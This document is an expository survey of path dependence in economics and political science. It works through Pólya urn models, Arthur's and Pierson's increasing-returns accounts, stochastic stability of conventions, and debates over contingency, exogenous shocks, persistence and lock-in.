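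If each customer asks only one earlier customer, the urn function is a straight line, (1 − p) + (2p − 1)x (Franchini 2025, *Large deviations for generalized Pólya urns with nonbinary increments*). If customers always copy the person they ask, this is the Pólya urn, and any share can be the final one. If they sometimes do the opposite, however rarely, the slope is less than 1 and the market ends up evenly split. Friedman's urn shows the same fragility. By contrast, a small change in p only slightly moves the two equilibria of the three-person rule, which is a good reason to prefer the S-shaped curve as a model of social path dependence. Pierson also thinks that models with only two equilibria probably come closer to most real cases.

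Sometimes a curve touches the diagonal at a point without crossing it. A share just below this point tends to rise towards it, while one just above tends to rise away from it. Whether the share can converge to the point depends on how quickly the curve approaches the diagonal as the share rises towards the point. *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?* identifies the critical speed. If the expected approach is slow compared with the shrinking random fluctuations, the share can settle there permanently. Otherwise, chance eventually pushes it past.

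The approach to an equilibrium can also be very slow, because each new customer changes the share less than the one before. With p = 0.9, the slope at one half is 1.2, and a small deviation from one half grows in proportion to N to the power 0.2, so it doubles only when the number of customers grows 32-fold. A product with 51 per cent of the first 1,000 customers would on average reach 52 per cent only when the market had about 32,000 customers, and it would have only about a three in four chance of ending up with the majority. An observer at this stage could easily conclude that an even split is the equilibrium.

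### When a lead becomes permanent

In another branch of the theory, an option's probability of attracting the next adoption is proportional to a feedback function g(j) of its absolute number of past adoptions, j. Iyer (2024) shows in *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* that one option eventually takes all further adoptions if and only if the sum of 1/g(j) over all j is finite, and that one option eventually takes a permanent lead if and only if the sum of 1/g(j)² is finite.

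An argument due to Herman Rubin explains the first condition. In it, each option gains adopters independently in continuous time, at a rate g(j) when it has j, so the average wait for the next adopter is 1/g(j). If these waits add up to a finite total, an option gains infinitely many adopters in a finite time. One option gets there first, and from some point on it wins every adoption. The second condition comes from comparing the times at which two options reach the same size. Each further adoption adds a random amount to the gap between these times, with a variance proportional to 1/g(j)². If the variances have a finite sum, the gap settles down and one option ends up permanently ahead of the other; otherwise, the gap keeps changing sign.

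For feedback of the form g(j) = jᵖ with two options, the results are as follows.

| Feedback strength p | Leader | Long-run shares |
|---|---|---|
| ½ or less | Lead keeps changing hands | Even |
| Between ½ and 1 | One option leads for good | Even |
| Exactly 1 (Pólya urn) | One option leads for good | Any split |
| More than 1 | One option leads for good | One option takes all later adoptions |

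When p is between ½ and 1, chance decides which option leads permanently, but its lead shrinks toward zero as a share of the market. Whether such a process counts as path dependent is therefore a matter of which outcome we care about. Early events have a permanent effect on whether a firm can advertise itself as the market leader, but no effect on its long-run market share.

Under these theorems, some option becomes the permanent leader, but it need not be the first to get ahead. The first adoption matters more when feedback is stronger. With p = 2 and one initial unit of each option, the option that gains the first adoption takes every later one in about 54 per cent of runs. In the Pólya urn, this never happens. *Positive Reinforced Generalized Time-Dependent Pólya Urns via Stochastic Approximation* extends the result for strong feedback to processes that add several units at a time, in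 numbers that may vary, and proves that one randomly selected option eventually receives every new unit.

Rubin's clocks are memoryless, so the remaining wait for an option's next adoption does not depend on how long the option has already waited. This is a strong assumption for options such as companies that grow in irregular steps. Iyer relaxes it by allowing much more general waiting times, and finds that permanent leadership still either happens with certainty or never happens.

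### Why politics may reinforce early choices

How far these models apply to society depends on how strongly real choices reinforce themselves. Pierson takes four sources of reinforcement from Arthur's work on technology. Large set-up costs give people a reason to keep using what they have already paid for. People get better at using something with practice. Many things are worth more if others choose them too. And people back the option they expect to win, which helps it win.

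Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to such effects. Political groups are hard to start, and few people want to put effort into a party or campaign that others will not join. Laws bind even those who dislike them, so people adapt their skills and relationships to the existing rules. Pierson draws on the economic historian Douglass North's observation that if institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. People in power can also widen a small initial advantage by changing the rules in their own favour. Finally, politics has nothing like prices to show what works, and people tend to filter out information that does not fit their existing views.

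The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis had objected that avoidable, harmful lock-in should be rare. If a technology is better in the long run, patents and capital markets can help an investor profit by carrying it through its early losses. Pierson grants that this argument has considerable merit for firms choosing between products. But investors have too little reason to fund a growing industrial region, for example, because many of the benefits go to other people. Patents and capital markets help even less with institutions, since nobody can patent a constitution, and well-functioning capital markets are themselves the product of institutions. In politics, inefficient bodies rarely face rivals that could take away their "customers", voters act only occasionally, politicians have short time horizons, and most decision rules favour the status quo.

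Pierson's evidence on how long political organisations last comes from Theda Skocpol, who identified 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (or half that for groups open to one sex). Of these, 26 were still above the threshold in the late 1990s. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 had stayed above it for at least five decades. This persistence is impressive given how much the country changed, but the sample contains only groups that grew very large at some point, which probably favours those with staying power. The figures also do not show that other groups could have taken their place. Evidence of reinforcement is enough for Pierson, because he defines path dependence as increasing returns, but a definition based on several equilibria also requires evidence that other outcomes were possible.

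### Increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient

Page uses a pair of urns to separate the two ideas. He says an urn has increasing returns if drawing a colour always raises the chance of drawing it again in the next round.

The Balancing Pólya urn starts with one ball each of red, maroon, green and brown. If we draw red, we add a maroon ball, and if we draw maroon, we add a red one. Green and brown are paired in the same way. A red first draw lowers the chance of red from 1/4 to 1/5, so the urn does not have increasing returns. But the same draw raises the combined chance of red and maroon from 1/2 to 3/5. If we paint the red balls maroon and the green balls brown, we get a Pólya urn that starts with two balls of each colour, and the long-run share of either colour can take any value. Page suggests that institutions may work like this, with each one creating conditions that favour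 a different but complementary institution.

Another of Page's examples has path dependence with no reinforcement at any level, whereas a sceptic could argue that the previous urn has increasing returns for pairs of colours. An urn starts with ten maroon and ten brown balls. In each of the first 19 rounds we draw a ball and throw it away, and from then on we keep drawing the one that remains. Drawing maroon first lowers the chance of maroon on the next draw to 9/19, yet the early draws determine which single colour is drawn for ever after. The path dependence comes from the scarcity of balls.

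Page uses the Biased Pólya urn to show that increasing returns are not sufficient for path dependence. Each colour reinforces itself, but brown takes over in every run because a brown draw in round t adds 2t balls, while a maroon draw adds at most one maroon ball. After n rounds there are at most n + 1 maroon balls, whereas the number of brown balls grows roughly with the square of n.

Page writes that if we could rerun the history of the early car market a million times, petrol would probably win almost every time. In Page's account, petrol, steam and electric cars all benefited from falling production costs and growing supply networks, and electric cars outsold petrol cars at first. But electricity could not be carried in a can, its supply was confined to the cities, and most Americans lived in the country.

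Arthur, by contrast, thinks that steam cars might have been better than petrol cars with the same development. Petrol gained a decisive lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two of its variants were temporarily ahead of steam cars, and manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol cars and produced them in large numbers. Page's argument is strongest against the electric car. It doesn't rule out steam, because steam cars also burn a fuel that people can carry to a farm in a can. The disagreement is over whether petrol's advantage over steam in those years was large enough for it to win even if chance events had gone differently. Evidence of increasing returns in both technologies is not enough to settle this.

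In the numerical example of Arthur's model, if nine out of ten arrivals are R-adopters, who prefer A, then A wins about 99.9 per cent of the time. B could still win, so the process technically has two equilibria, but early events almost never change the result. Path dependence of this kind is a matter of degree, and a useful measure of it is the probability that another run would have ended differently.

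Page argues that negative effects between options are often the real cause of path dependence. In his model of government projects, the government cannot cancel an approved project, but it can return to a rejected one. Suppose three projects each lose 5 points alone, but each pair gains 6 points from being together. The government rejects the first, and then rejects the second because the pair would lose 4. When the third arrives, all three together are worth 18 − 15 = 3, so the government approves them all. The order makes no difference. Page proves that if the effects between projects are only positive, there is always an optimal rule whose result does not depend on the order.

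If one project is worth 4 points and another 6, but having both loses 8 points through interference, the order decides the result, because whichever comes first wins approval and makes the other not worth adding. Arthur's technologies interfere in this way, since he counts technologies as competing only if adopting one tends to displace or preclude the other. In such cases, an analyst should look for what keeps people from having both options, as well as what makes each option more attractive with use.

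### Rare deviations and the very long run

In the models described so far, adopters leave a permanent record that later adopters respond to. Game theorists have also studied fixed groups of people who follow a convention and can change their behaviour every day.

Suppose ten people meet in pairs. Two people who both follow convention A get 5 points each, two who both follow B get 3 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. If a share x of the group follows A, then following A yields 5x on average and following B yields 3(1 − x), so A is better whenever x is more than 3/8. After the first day, each person chooses whichever convention would have been best against the previous day's behaviour. If at least four of the ten follow A on the first day, the group reaches the absorbing state in which everyone follows A, and if three or fewer do, it reaches the one in which everyone follows B.

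Now suppose that each person departs from the better choice on 5 per cent of days, by mistake or to try something new. A group that follows B moves to A when at least four members deviate on the same day, which happens about once in 1,000 days. A group that follows A moves to B only when at least seven deviate on the same day, which happens about once in 12 million days. Every state can now be reached from every other, so by the Ergodic Theorem there is a single long-run distribution, in which the group follows A about 99.99 per cent of the time, wherever it started.

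Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced this approach in 1990. A convention is *stochastically stable* if the group still spends a positive share of its time there in the long run as the probability of a deviation shrinks towards zero. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Young, showed in 1993 that in games like the one above, this is the convention a person would choose if they thought others equally likely to do either. It need not be the one that pays best. Suppose hunting a stag together pays 4 points, while hunting hares pays 3 whatever the others do. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if more than three-quarters of the group take part, so it takes just over a quarter to upset the stag hunt and more than three-quarters to establish it. Hare hunting therefore prevails in the very long run. The prospects are better when people only need to agree on some set of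 rules. For such cases, *Social Coordination and Social Change* argues that when people choose best replies, with some inertia and error, they end up with institutions that are efficient, and fair in the sense that they divide the gains near the middle of the possible range.

Even if deviations can eventually undo any convention, history can still determine which equilibrium prevails for a very long time. The group of ten needs on average about 970 days, or under three years, to move from B to A. With fifty people, at least 19 have to deviate on the same day, and the average wait is about 780 billion days, or two billion years. If the ten people deviate on 1 per cent of days instead of 5, their wait grows from under three years to nearly 1,400 years. The theory's prediction becomes sharper as deviations become rarer, but the time it takes to come true grows very quickly.

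Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the wait depends heavily on who interacts with whom. If the fifty people are arranged in a ring and each responds only to the two people next to them, one neighbour who follows A is enough to make A the better choice, since a half is more than 3/8. Once two adjacent people happen to deviate on the same day, each gives the other a reason to continue, and A spreads by about one person on each side per day. Two adjacent people deviate together about once every nine days, so the whole ring will probably have changed within a month or so, instead of two billion years. More generally, in networks of small, close-knit groups, the expected wait has an upper limit that does not grow with the population.

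Random deviations do not always undo the effects of early choices, even in the long run. In Franchini's three-person rule, one customer in ten goes against the majority indefinitely, yet the market keeps two separate equilibria. Customers can ask anyone who has ever bought the product, so the record grows without limit and each deviation counts for less than the one before. In Young's 1993 model, people consult only a sample of recent behaviour. The record therefore has a fixed length, an unlucky run of deviations can fill it, and the process has a single long-run distribution. Whether random deviations eventually undo an early choice thus depends on whether its effects accumulate or newer behaviour replaces them.

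Because these waits differ so much, a claim of path dependence needs a stated time horizon. One way to state it is to compare the probabilities of an outcome at a given date after two different beginnings. If the group of ten with 5 per cent deviations begins with B, the probability that it follows B after one year is 69 per cent, whereas if it begins with A, it almost certainly does not follow B by then. After ten years, the probability that the group that began with B still follows it is 2 per cent. The group's convention is therefore strongly path dependent over one year but hardly at all over ten. A group of fifty people who all respond to one another would keep its first convention for longer than any period a historian could study.

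## Whether the triggering events must be accidents or outside shocks

In the models described so far, chance selects the equilibrium, through a draw from an urn, the order of a queue or a dog that runs into the road. Some authors make accident part of the definition, so a development doesn't count as path dependent if a historian can explain how it began. Others bring in shocks from outside the system to start or end a path.

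### Three meanings of "contingent"

Mahoney's 2000 article limits path dependence to historical sequences in which "contingent events set into motion institutional patterns or event chains" with deterministic properties. According to *Path dependency and contingency*, the analyst must trace the outcome back to particular events and show that earlier conditions do not explain those events. The events may start a self-reinforcing sequence, in which an institution forms and keeps reproducing itself, or a reactive sequence, in which each event causes the next.

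Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, describes Stanley Lieberson's objection to the deterministic half of this definition. If each of three steps follows the expected path with probability 0.8, all three do so only 51 per cent of the time, and with probability 0.7 only 34 per cent. This is a serious problem for reactive sequences, whose steps are separate events. Self-reinforcement can avoid it by making each step more certain than the last. In the earlier urn with feedback strength 2, the option that gains the first adoption wins the next ones with probabilities 4/5, 9/10, 16/17 and so on, as long as it keeps winning, which gives it a 54 per cent chance of winning them all.

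Jack Goldstone, another historical sociologist, gave a related definition in 1998, which Vergne quotes in *Chance and necessity revisited*, a conference paper on organisations. Under this definition, a system is path dependent if no particular set of initial conditions determines its outcome over a period. Vergne writes this formally as P(O|I) < 1 for every outcome O and every set of initial conditions I. Coin tossing meets this condition if the outcome is the number of heads in 100 tosses, but not if it is the long-run share of heads, which is one half with probability one. In the Pólya urn, initial conditions determine neither the number of balls of one colour in 100 draws nor their long-run share. Goldstone's definition must therefore refer to the long run to exclude coin tossing. It is also weaker than Mahoney's, because a later event may have an explanation as long as the initial conditions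 did not determine it.

Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, found eight uses of the word "contingent", including "dependent on something else", "due to free will" and "unpredictable", and concluded that it has too many meanings to be useful. For path dependence, it is important to separate three:

- An event is *random* if nothing before it determines it. The draws from the Pólya urn are random by construction.
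- An event is *too small to notice* if it is finer than the observer's model can capture. This is Arthur's sense. In a passage from 1988 that Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe (2010), in *Path Dependence or Path Creation?*, quote, he wrote that someone with infinitely detailed knowledge of meetings, contracts and political interests could presumably work out the winning technology in advance.
- An event is *unexplained by the theory in use* if that theory cannot predict or explain it, even as a matter of probability. This is Mahoney's sense.

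An event can be contingent in one sense but not in another. Ballinger mentions the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, which was contingent only from the point of view of life on Earth. It was certainly not small, and it need not have been random, since aliens who knew the paths of asteroids could have predicted it.

A computer simulation of the Pólya urn typically involves no randomness. The computer calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value by a fixed formula, so anyone who knows both can explain every draw. Yet a different starting value leads to a different final share of maroon balls. The long-run share can depend on early draws even when those draws are not random.

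Mahoney's later work with García-Montoya makes the role of theory explicit. In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, they call an event contingent if it was unexpected, given well-specified expectations. They measure contingency by the share of possible cases in which the event does not happen, so an event with an 80 per cent probability is 20 per cent contingent.

If an event is contingent when a theory cannot explain it, the same event can be contingent for one theory and not for another. George Stephenson's choice of railway gauge is easy to explain by his earlier work with that width on coal tramways, but it is contingent for a theory in which engineers choose the gauge with the greatest technical merit. If path dependence requires this kind of contingency, then the less a theory explains, the more path dependence its users will find. The management scholars Jean-Philippe Vergne and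 Rodolphe Durand recognized this problem and asked that contingency be a credible assumption and not "a patch for lacking data".

Mahoney argued in 2008 that an event in a single case can only have a real probability of 0 or 1, because it either happens or does not. If so, nothing in a single history is a matter of chance, and events can be contingent only relative to expectations, which is how Mahoney uses the term. Dunning, who uses "contingent" to mean subject to chance, replies that people routinely judge how likely past events were. For example, commanders reviewing a successful mission care whether it had a high risk of failure.

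### Whether a path needs an accident

Vergne gives two reasons why a path must begin with contingent events. Without them, people would choose the best option available at the time, so no other path would have been open. And if one cause both started the path and kept it going, path dependence would add nothing to an ordinary explanation. QWERTY, for example, would have been the best keyboard from the start if early users chose it because it served them best, before any self-reinforcement began.

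But these reasons do not require an accident. In Arthur's numerical example, technology B wins if enough S-adopters arrive first. Suppose B's maker arranges this by opening its first shop in a town full of S-adopters. A historian can fully explain the order of arrival, yet A would have won if the R-adopters had come first. The shop's location started the path, but the benefit of using what others use sustained it. Vergne's reasons therefore support a weaker requirement, that the early events could have gone otherwise and that what caused them is not what keeps the path going.

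Randomness is also hard to establish from a single record. Vergne uses a definition from information theory, by which a sequence is random if no much shorter description can reproduce it. Twenty adoptions of B in a row can be described as "B twenty times", so they look less random than an irregular mix of A and B. Vergne suggests that the skill of B's promoters could well explain such a run.

Self-reinforcement often turns a chance start into a long run of one option, so a long run is weak evidence that anyone planned the start. The first twenty draws from a Pólya urn are all maroon once in 21 attempts, because every number of maroon draws from 0 to 20 is equally likely. A fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

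García-Montoya and Mahoney distinguish contingency from causal importance, which depends on how necessary or sufficient an event was for the outcome. They call an event *critical* only if it is both contingent and important. In the urn, for example, the first and hundredth draws are both 50 per cent contingent, because before drawing begins each is equally likely to be maroon or brown. Changing the first draw from brown to maroon raises the chance that maroon ends up in the majority from 25 to 75 per cent. Changing the hundredth, with the first 99 left as they were, raises it by only about one percentage point on average.

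### Deliberate choices

Political scientists who explain institutions by their history often begin with a *critical juncture*, a short period in which an institution could develop in several directions. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen define it as a relatively short period when economic, cultural, ideological and organisational influences on political action are much weaker than usual. Powerful people then have more options, and their decisions may have far greater consequences. The outcome is contingent because it depends on what people decide, but their decisions need not be random or small.

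*Path dependency and contingency* uses the American Interstate highway programme as an example of a contingent beginning. The programme favoured cars over trains in the 1950s, and an American passenger railway would now struggle to cover its costs. The programme was a deliberate government policy on a huge scale, but it counts as contingent because other policies were feasible at the time.

Choices at a critical juncture may also result from earlier conditions. Capoccia and Kelemen complain that large historical comparisons often explain differences between countries by such conditions and give the juncture itself little role. By contrast, Dan Slater and Erica Simmons, whose work Dunning discusses, deliberately leave contingency out of their definition of a critical juncture and stress the "critical antecedents" that shape it.

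How much the juncture contributes to the difference between two countries depends on how likely earlier conditions made each choice. Suppose that earlier conditions give one country a 95 per cent chance of choosing institution A, and the other a 95 per cent chance of choosing B. They will diverge this way in about 90 per cent of reruns, so earlier conditions explain most of the difference. If each country instead has an even chance of choosing either institution, they still diverge half the time, but earlier conditions do not help to predict which country chooses which, so the difference comes from the choices made at the juncture.

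Vergne and Durand define contingent events as "unpredictable, non-purposive, and somewhat random", which excludes deliberate choice. One of their examples is the good fortune that brought William Shockley, a pioneer of the transistor, back to Palo Alto in the 1950s. Garud and colleagues reply that Shockley went to California after failing to find suitable investors on the East Coast, and that Frederick Terman, who attracted him there, was determined to build an electronics industry around Stanford, so both men acted with a purpose. Another of Vergne and Durand's examples is Pfizer's discovery of Viagra as a side effect of a drug for high blood pressure. It is very hard for an outsider to determine whether Pfizer's researchers were lucky or were clever enough to look for side effects.

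The objection to the word "non-purposive" is a good one, because a definition that excludes purpose makes path dependence a matter of people's motives, although Silicon Valley might have developed somewhere else whether Shockley moved by design or by luck. David also rejected the idea that "historical accidents" must be irrational or arbitrary actions. Garud and colleagues explain that, for David, historical contingency means that the present state arose only because certain earlier states did. Hogan writes in *The Critical Juncture Concept's Evolving Capacity to Explain Policy Change* that later research on critical junctures has also moved away from contingency and gives the leading role to ideas and the people who act on them.

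### Whether an outside shock must start the path

Vergne and Durand define path dependence as a process in which initial conditions have only a weak influence, contingent events select a path, self-reinforcing mechanisms sustain it, and the process locks in to one of the possible outcomes "if no exogenous shock disturbs the system". An exogenous shock is an event that affects a system but comes from outside the model of that system. Authors disagree about whether such a shock must start a path, whether later shocks must be absent, and whether only a shock can end the path.

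Bramson says Pierson holds that exogenous shocks select which equilibrium a system reaches, and objects that shocks do not seem necessary for a definition of path dependence. He does not say which of Pierson's works he means, and the 2000 article on increasing returns does not support this reading. Its main model is the Pólya urn, in which chance is part of the process. Pierson also writes that relatively small events can have lasting consequences if they happen at the right moment. He mentions depressions and wars, but as examples of shocks whose effects depend on when they occur. He notes that analysts usually attribute turning points to "exogenous shocks", often after the fact. He would rather ask what disrupted the mechanisms that had sustained the old path.

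Bramson's objection is still right as a point about definitions. A Pólya urn can end up anywhere between all brown and all maroon without any outside event, so a definition that required an outside shock at the start would exclude the most familiar model of path dependence.

Rixen and Viola (2009), in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, draw the line in the opposite place. They argue that a process is path dependent only if it is both self-reinforcing and endogenous, meaning that the restrictions on later choices come from earlier stages of the process itself. Wars, revolutions and natural disasters can start a new path, but they are exogenous and so not part of the concept. Rixen and Viola think that scholars have applied the term too widely because they mix inside and outside causes without saying so. They sort the sources of institutional change as follows:

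| Effect on the institution | Source outside the institution | Source inside the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Maintains it | Police who punish rule-breakers | Members who cooperate as long as others do |
| Strengthens it | Subsidies | Learning and coordination effects (path dependence) |
| Weakens it | New social norms, public shaming | A mandate that expires once the institution has done its job |

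The scheme helps clarify what a claim of path dependence excludes. For example, an institution that survives only because the police enforce it is persistent but not path dependent. However, the scheme does not require that another outcome was possible. In the earlier market where all adopters have the same tastes, adoption is endogenous and self-reinforcing, but A wins in every rerun.

An outside shock can also matter without determining which path is taken. Soifer (2010), in *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures*, separates permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on people's actions, from productive conditions, which make cases diverge while the constraints are loose. In Arthur's model, the old technology has become obsolete for reasons the model does not explain. This opens the choice between A and B, which is then decided by the order in which adopters arrive. Similarly,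 a war may explain why a country needed a new constitution but not why it chose the one it did. Collier and Munck report that scholars of gradual change think research on critical junctures relies too much on outside shocks and neglects human agency. Soifer's distinction partly answers this criticism, because an account can include both shocks and agency as long as it says which of them produced the divergence.

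### Shocks after the path has begun

Vergne and Durand's last condition describes what would happen without a shock, so a technology that lost its market after an outside shock could still have been path dependent. But a defender of lock-in can attribute any escape from it to a shock. Garud and colleagues point out that VHS was bound to give way to another recording system and that QWERTY may eventually give way to voice recognition. If every such change counts as a shock, no evidence could show that the process was not locked in. An analyst therefore has to identify shocks independently of the changes those shocks are supposed to explain, for example by listing the possible kinds in advance or by using statistical methods to find transitions that are unusual for the system.

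In the Pólya urn, later shocks do not remove path dependence. Suppose someone adds 50 maroon balls to an urn that is half maroon. If the urn held 10 balls, the maroon share jumps from 50 to 92 per cent. If it held 1,000, the share rises only to 52 per cent. Either way, the expected share stays at its new level, because the urn has no tendency to return to its earlier share. The shock becomes part of the history, and its effect depends on when it arrives, as Pierson argues for depressions and wars.

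A process with separate stable equilibria reacts differently to shocks. In the market where customers follow the majority of three earlier buyers 90 per cent of the time, product A's share settles at about 15 or about 85 per cent. If a shock lifts A's share from 15 to 40 per cent, the share tends to fall back, but if a shock lifts it to 60 per cent, the share will probably rise to 85. Vergne's description of path dependence, with locally stable equilibria that a process cannot leave on its own, fits this market better than it fits the Pólya urn.

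Small disturbances that never stop, such as the extra ball of the opposite colour in Friedman's urn, can have a larger effect than a single big one. For a claim about the long run, whether disturbances keep pushing in the same direction therefore matters more than whether any occurred. Pierson even expects path dependence to produce resilience to shocks. He thinks national economic systems will probably keep much of their character despite major changes in the world economy.

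### Ways out of a path

Vergne's paper states that only exogenous shocks can free a system from its history. This is true by definition if the path ends in an absorbing state. For example, nothing inside the cascade urn can restore a colour once it is gone. But many paths that look locked are only hard to leave. In the earlier example of ten people who follow convention B and deviate on 5 per cent of days, the group moves to the better convention after about 970 days on average. The deviations that cause this move are part of the model, so no outside shock is needed.

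Institutions can also undermine themselves. Rixen and Viola mention the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to eradicate polio, which lost its purpose when it succeeded. It survived by taking on a new goal. They also cite the argument that some empires declined because they took on more than they could manage.

Garud and colleagues go much further. They think that the picture of people trapped by chance events until a shock frees them leaves out human agency, and they propose to study *path creation* instead. In their account, people choose which parts of the past to build on, create self-reinforcement on purpose, and sometimes destroy what they have built before someone else does, so lock-in is only a temporary stabilisation. They describe how Sun Microsystems deliberately set several reinforcing mechanisms in motion to spread its Java technology, and how Microsoft first ignored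 Java in public and then embraced it to "poison" it. The Indian company Infosys set up procedures for questioning its own entrenched beliefs to avoid getting stuck.

These cases show that people inside a system can start and change paths, but not how often they succeed. Java and Infosys are well-known successes, and the comparison leaves out firms that tried to escape a path and failed. Agency does not remove the problem of coordination either. Garud and colleagues themselves note that people can be stuck in a situation that everyone involved would prefer to leave, and that outsiders such as policymakers can then help.

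In Pierson's example, a central authority solved this problem. The British government could change the rules so that everyone adopted metric units at the same time, which a market could hardly have arranged. He adds that the costs of switching were relatively low, and that governments will be much less willing or able to make such a change when the costs are high. A shock is therefore not the only way out of a path, but the alternatives depend on the cost of switching and on whether someone can coordinate it. Whether the British government was "outside" the system of weights and measures depends on how we define that system.

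### The argument from model boundaries

This last problem is general, and it provides an argument for Bramson's view that he does not spell out:

1. An event is an exogenous shock only in relation to a model, because "exogenous" means that it comes from outside that model.
2. An analyst can enlarge the model to include the source of the event.
3. In the larger model, the same event comes from inside, although nothing in the world has changed.
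4. Whether a process is path dependent should not change merely because someone describes more of it.

A definition of path dependence should therefore neither require nor forbid shocks, because under either rule the same history can count both as path dependent and as not path dependent.

The argument also applies to Rixen and Viola's requirement that a process be endogenous. One of their examples of outside reinforcement is a subsidy that depends on past success. Suppose that technologies A and B do not become more useful as more people adopt them, but a government pays each adopter one point for every earlier adopter of the same technology. People will then make the same choices as in Arthur's example. Under Rixen and Viola's requirement, the process is path dependent only if the government is part of the system. They accept that a variable may be exogenous to one institution and endogenous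 to another, but insist that which it is remains an empirical question. That is true only after the analyst has decided where the institution ends.

The randomness in a Pólya urn can be described as internal or external. It seems internal because the urn's rules give the probability of every draw. But we can also describe the urn as a machine with no randomness of its own, which receives a list of numbers between 0 and 1 from outside. The machine adds a maroon ball if the next number is below the current share of maroon, and a brown ball otherwise. Suppose it starts with one ball of each color. If the list begins 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, it adds maroon, maroon and brown. If the first number is 0.7 instead, it adds three brown balls. When the numbers are random, the machine behaves exactly like the urn, but an outside event drives every step.

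A definition of path dependence that requires an outside shock includes the machine but excludes the urn, although they produce the same results. Both are equilibrium dependent because their early steps affect the long-run share, so the test supports Bramson.

The best reply is that premise 4 is too strong, because every measurement has to fix a boundary. Page's categories depend on which states the analyst lists, and Bramson's own measures require a Markov model of the system. Even equilibrium dependence can change when the analyst expands the model. Suppose that only a war can make the earlier institution switch between its two forms, which it does with probability 1/1,000 each year. If the model leaves out wars, each form is an absorbing state and the starting form matters forever, but if the model includes them, the starting form has no effect on the long-run distribution.

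The reply is correct that every definition has boundaries, and an analyst should state where the system ends before making any claim about it. But that is no reason to include shocks in the definition. Once the boundary is fixed, "in the absence of exogenous shocks" means little more than "as long as the model holds". That condition applies to every model's predictions, including the prediction that a coin's share of heads will approach one half, so it does not help to distinguish path-dependent processes from others.

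The choice of boundary also matters less over shorter periods. In the example of the institution and the wars, the starting form changes the probability of each form after a century by 100 percentage points in the model without wars and by 82 points in the model with them. Two analysts who disagree about whether wars belong to the system can therefore largely agree about the next hundred years, as long as wars are rare.

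## Inertia, persistence and lock-in

An institution that only a war can change will probably keep its first form for a century, whichever model we use. We cannot tell from how long the form lasts whether history could have produced another, or whether people who wanted to change it would find this difficult. The literature uses the terms inertia, persistence and lock-in for these three matters, but authors often use one where they mean another.

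### Inertia

Mahoney's third requirement for path dependence, after early sensitivity and contingency, is *inertia*, the tendency of a process to keep moving towards the outcome it has begun to approach. Inertia differs between the two kinds of sequence that *Path dependency and contingency* takes from him. In a self-reinforcing sequence the same arrangement lasts, while in a reactive sequence the chain of responses continues, even if each response differs from the one before.

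Suppose a government bans trade unions. The union leaders respond by founding a party, the party wins an election, and the new government writes the right to strike into the constitution. If each step follows fairly predictably from the one before, the sequence has inertia in Mahoney's sense, even though it ends with the opposite of the ban. If employers instead organise their hiring around the ban and lobby to keep it, so that repeal becomes harder each year, the sequence is self-reinforcing.

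Pierson requires increasing returns for path dependence, so he would call only the lasting ban path dependent. But he notes that an early event may matter because it provokes a reaction in another direction.

Organisation theorists use the word "inertia" differently. In population ecology, a theory of how populations of organisations grow and die out, *structural inertia* comes from the routines that make an organisation reliable and accountable. These routines help it survive at first but later stop it from adapting. Schreyögg and Sydow (2011), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, point out that path dependence can cause such rigidity, but that a rigid organisation may not be path dependent.

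### Persistence and path dependence

*Persistence* is the lasting of a feature over time. Path dependence concerns what other histories would have produced. The two can occur together or separately:

| | Another history could have led to a different result | Every history leads to the same result |
|---|---|---|
| **Lasts long** | The 4 feet 8½ inch railway gauge | A port on a coast's only natural harbour |
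| **Soon passes** | This summer's fashionable colour | Extra ice-cream sales in a heatwave |

A port on a coast's only harbour may last a thousand years without being path dependent, because ships would have come there whoever settled the coast first. The early settlers' effect on its location is zero at every date. A summer fashion can be path dependent even though it lasts only a season. Suppose everyone imitates a few admired people, and blue becomes the fashion 90 per cent of the time if these people wear it in the first week and 10 per cent of the time if they don't. Their choice that week then changes the probability of a blue summer by 80 percentage points. By the following year a new fashion has started from scratch, and the effect is zero, so the fashion is path dependent over a season but not over a decade.

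A historian with only one record cannot tell from duration alone whether a railway gauge and a port persist for different reasons. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a study of the typewriter keyboard, Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue that many things that seem stuck in time have a single equilibrium and are merely slow to reach it. They therefore adopt three tests from the political scientists John Jackson and Ken Kollman. There should be a theoretical reason for the initial state to last, the initial conditions should still matter after a very long time, and the system should have settled into an equilibrium through variables internal to it.

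Schreyögg and Sydow list other sources of persistence that scholars confuse with path dependence. Managers may stick to a bad decision to avoid wasting what they have spent or admitting a mistake. An institution may last because outsiders regard it as legitimate. Founders may *imprint* an organisation with the ideas and resources of their time, as in a study of the Paris Opera, which Pierre Perrin founded in 1669 with the support of Louis XIV.

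Schreyögg and Sydow exclude imprinting from path dependence because of its mechanism. An imprinted pattern exists from the first day and continues, whereas a path forms through later self-reinforcement. But if another founder would have given the Opera a different structure, and the Opera would have kept that one instead, then imprinting works like the Founder urn, in which every later draw repeats the first. Page counts that urn as path dependent. Such an organisation therefore meets Page's definition but not Schreyögg and Sydow's, while a port on the only harbour meets neither.

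### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in concerns how hard it is to leave a state. Under the strictest definition, a process is locked in when it has entered an absorbing state, which it has zero probability of leaving. This definition does not allow for degrees of lock-in, and few social arrangements meet it, because legislatures can repeal laws and people can learn new habits.

Margaret Levi's definition of path dependence, which Pierson quotes, requires only that "the costs of reversal are very high". She compares a country's development to climbing a tree. A climber can turn around or move to another branch, and must do so if the first one dies, but she tends to follow the branch on which she began. The costs of reversal can be higher or lower, and Pierson adds that they rise over time in a self-reinforcing process.

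Reversal also depends on who would bear the losses. In the earlier example, ten people follow convention B and earn 3 points from each meeting, though each would earn 5 if everyone followed convention A. A person who switches alone earns nothing and so loses 3 points per meeting. If all ten switch together, each gains 2. The group therefore benefits from reversal if someone can organise it and A is easy to learn, even though anyone who switches alone is worse off.

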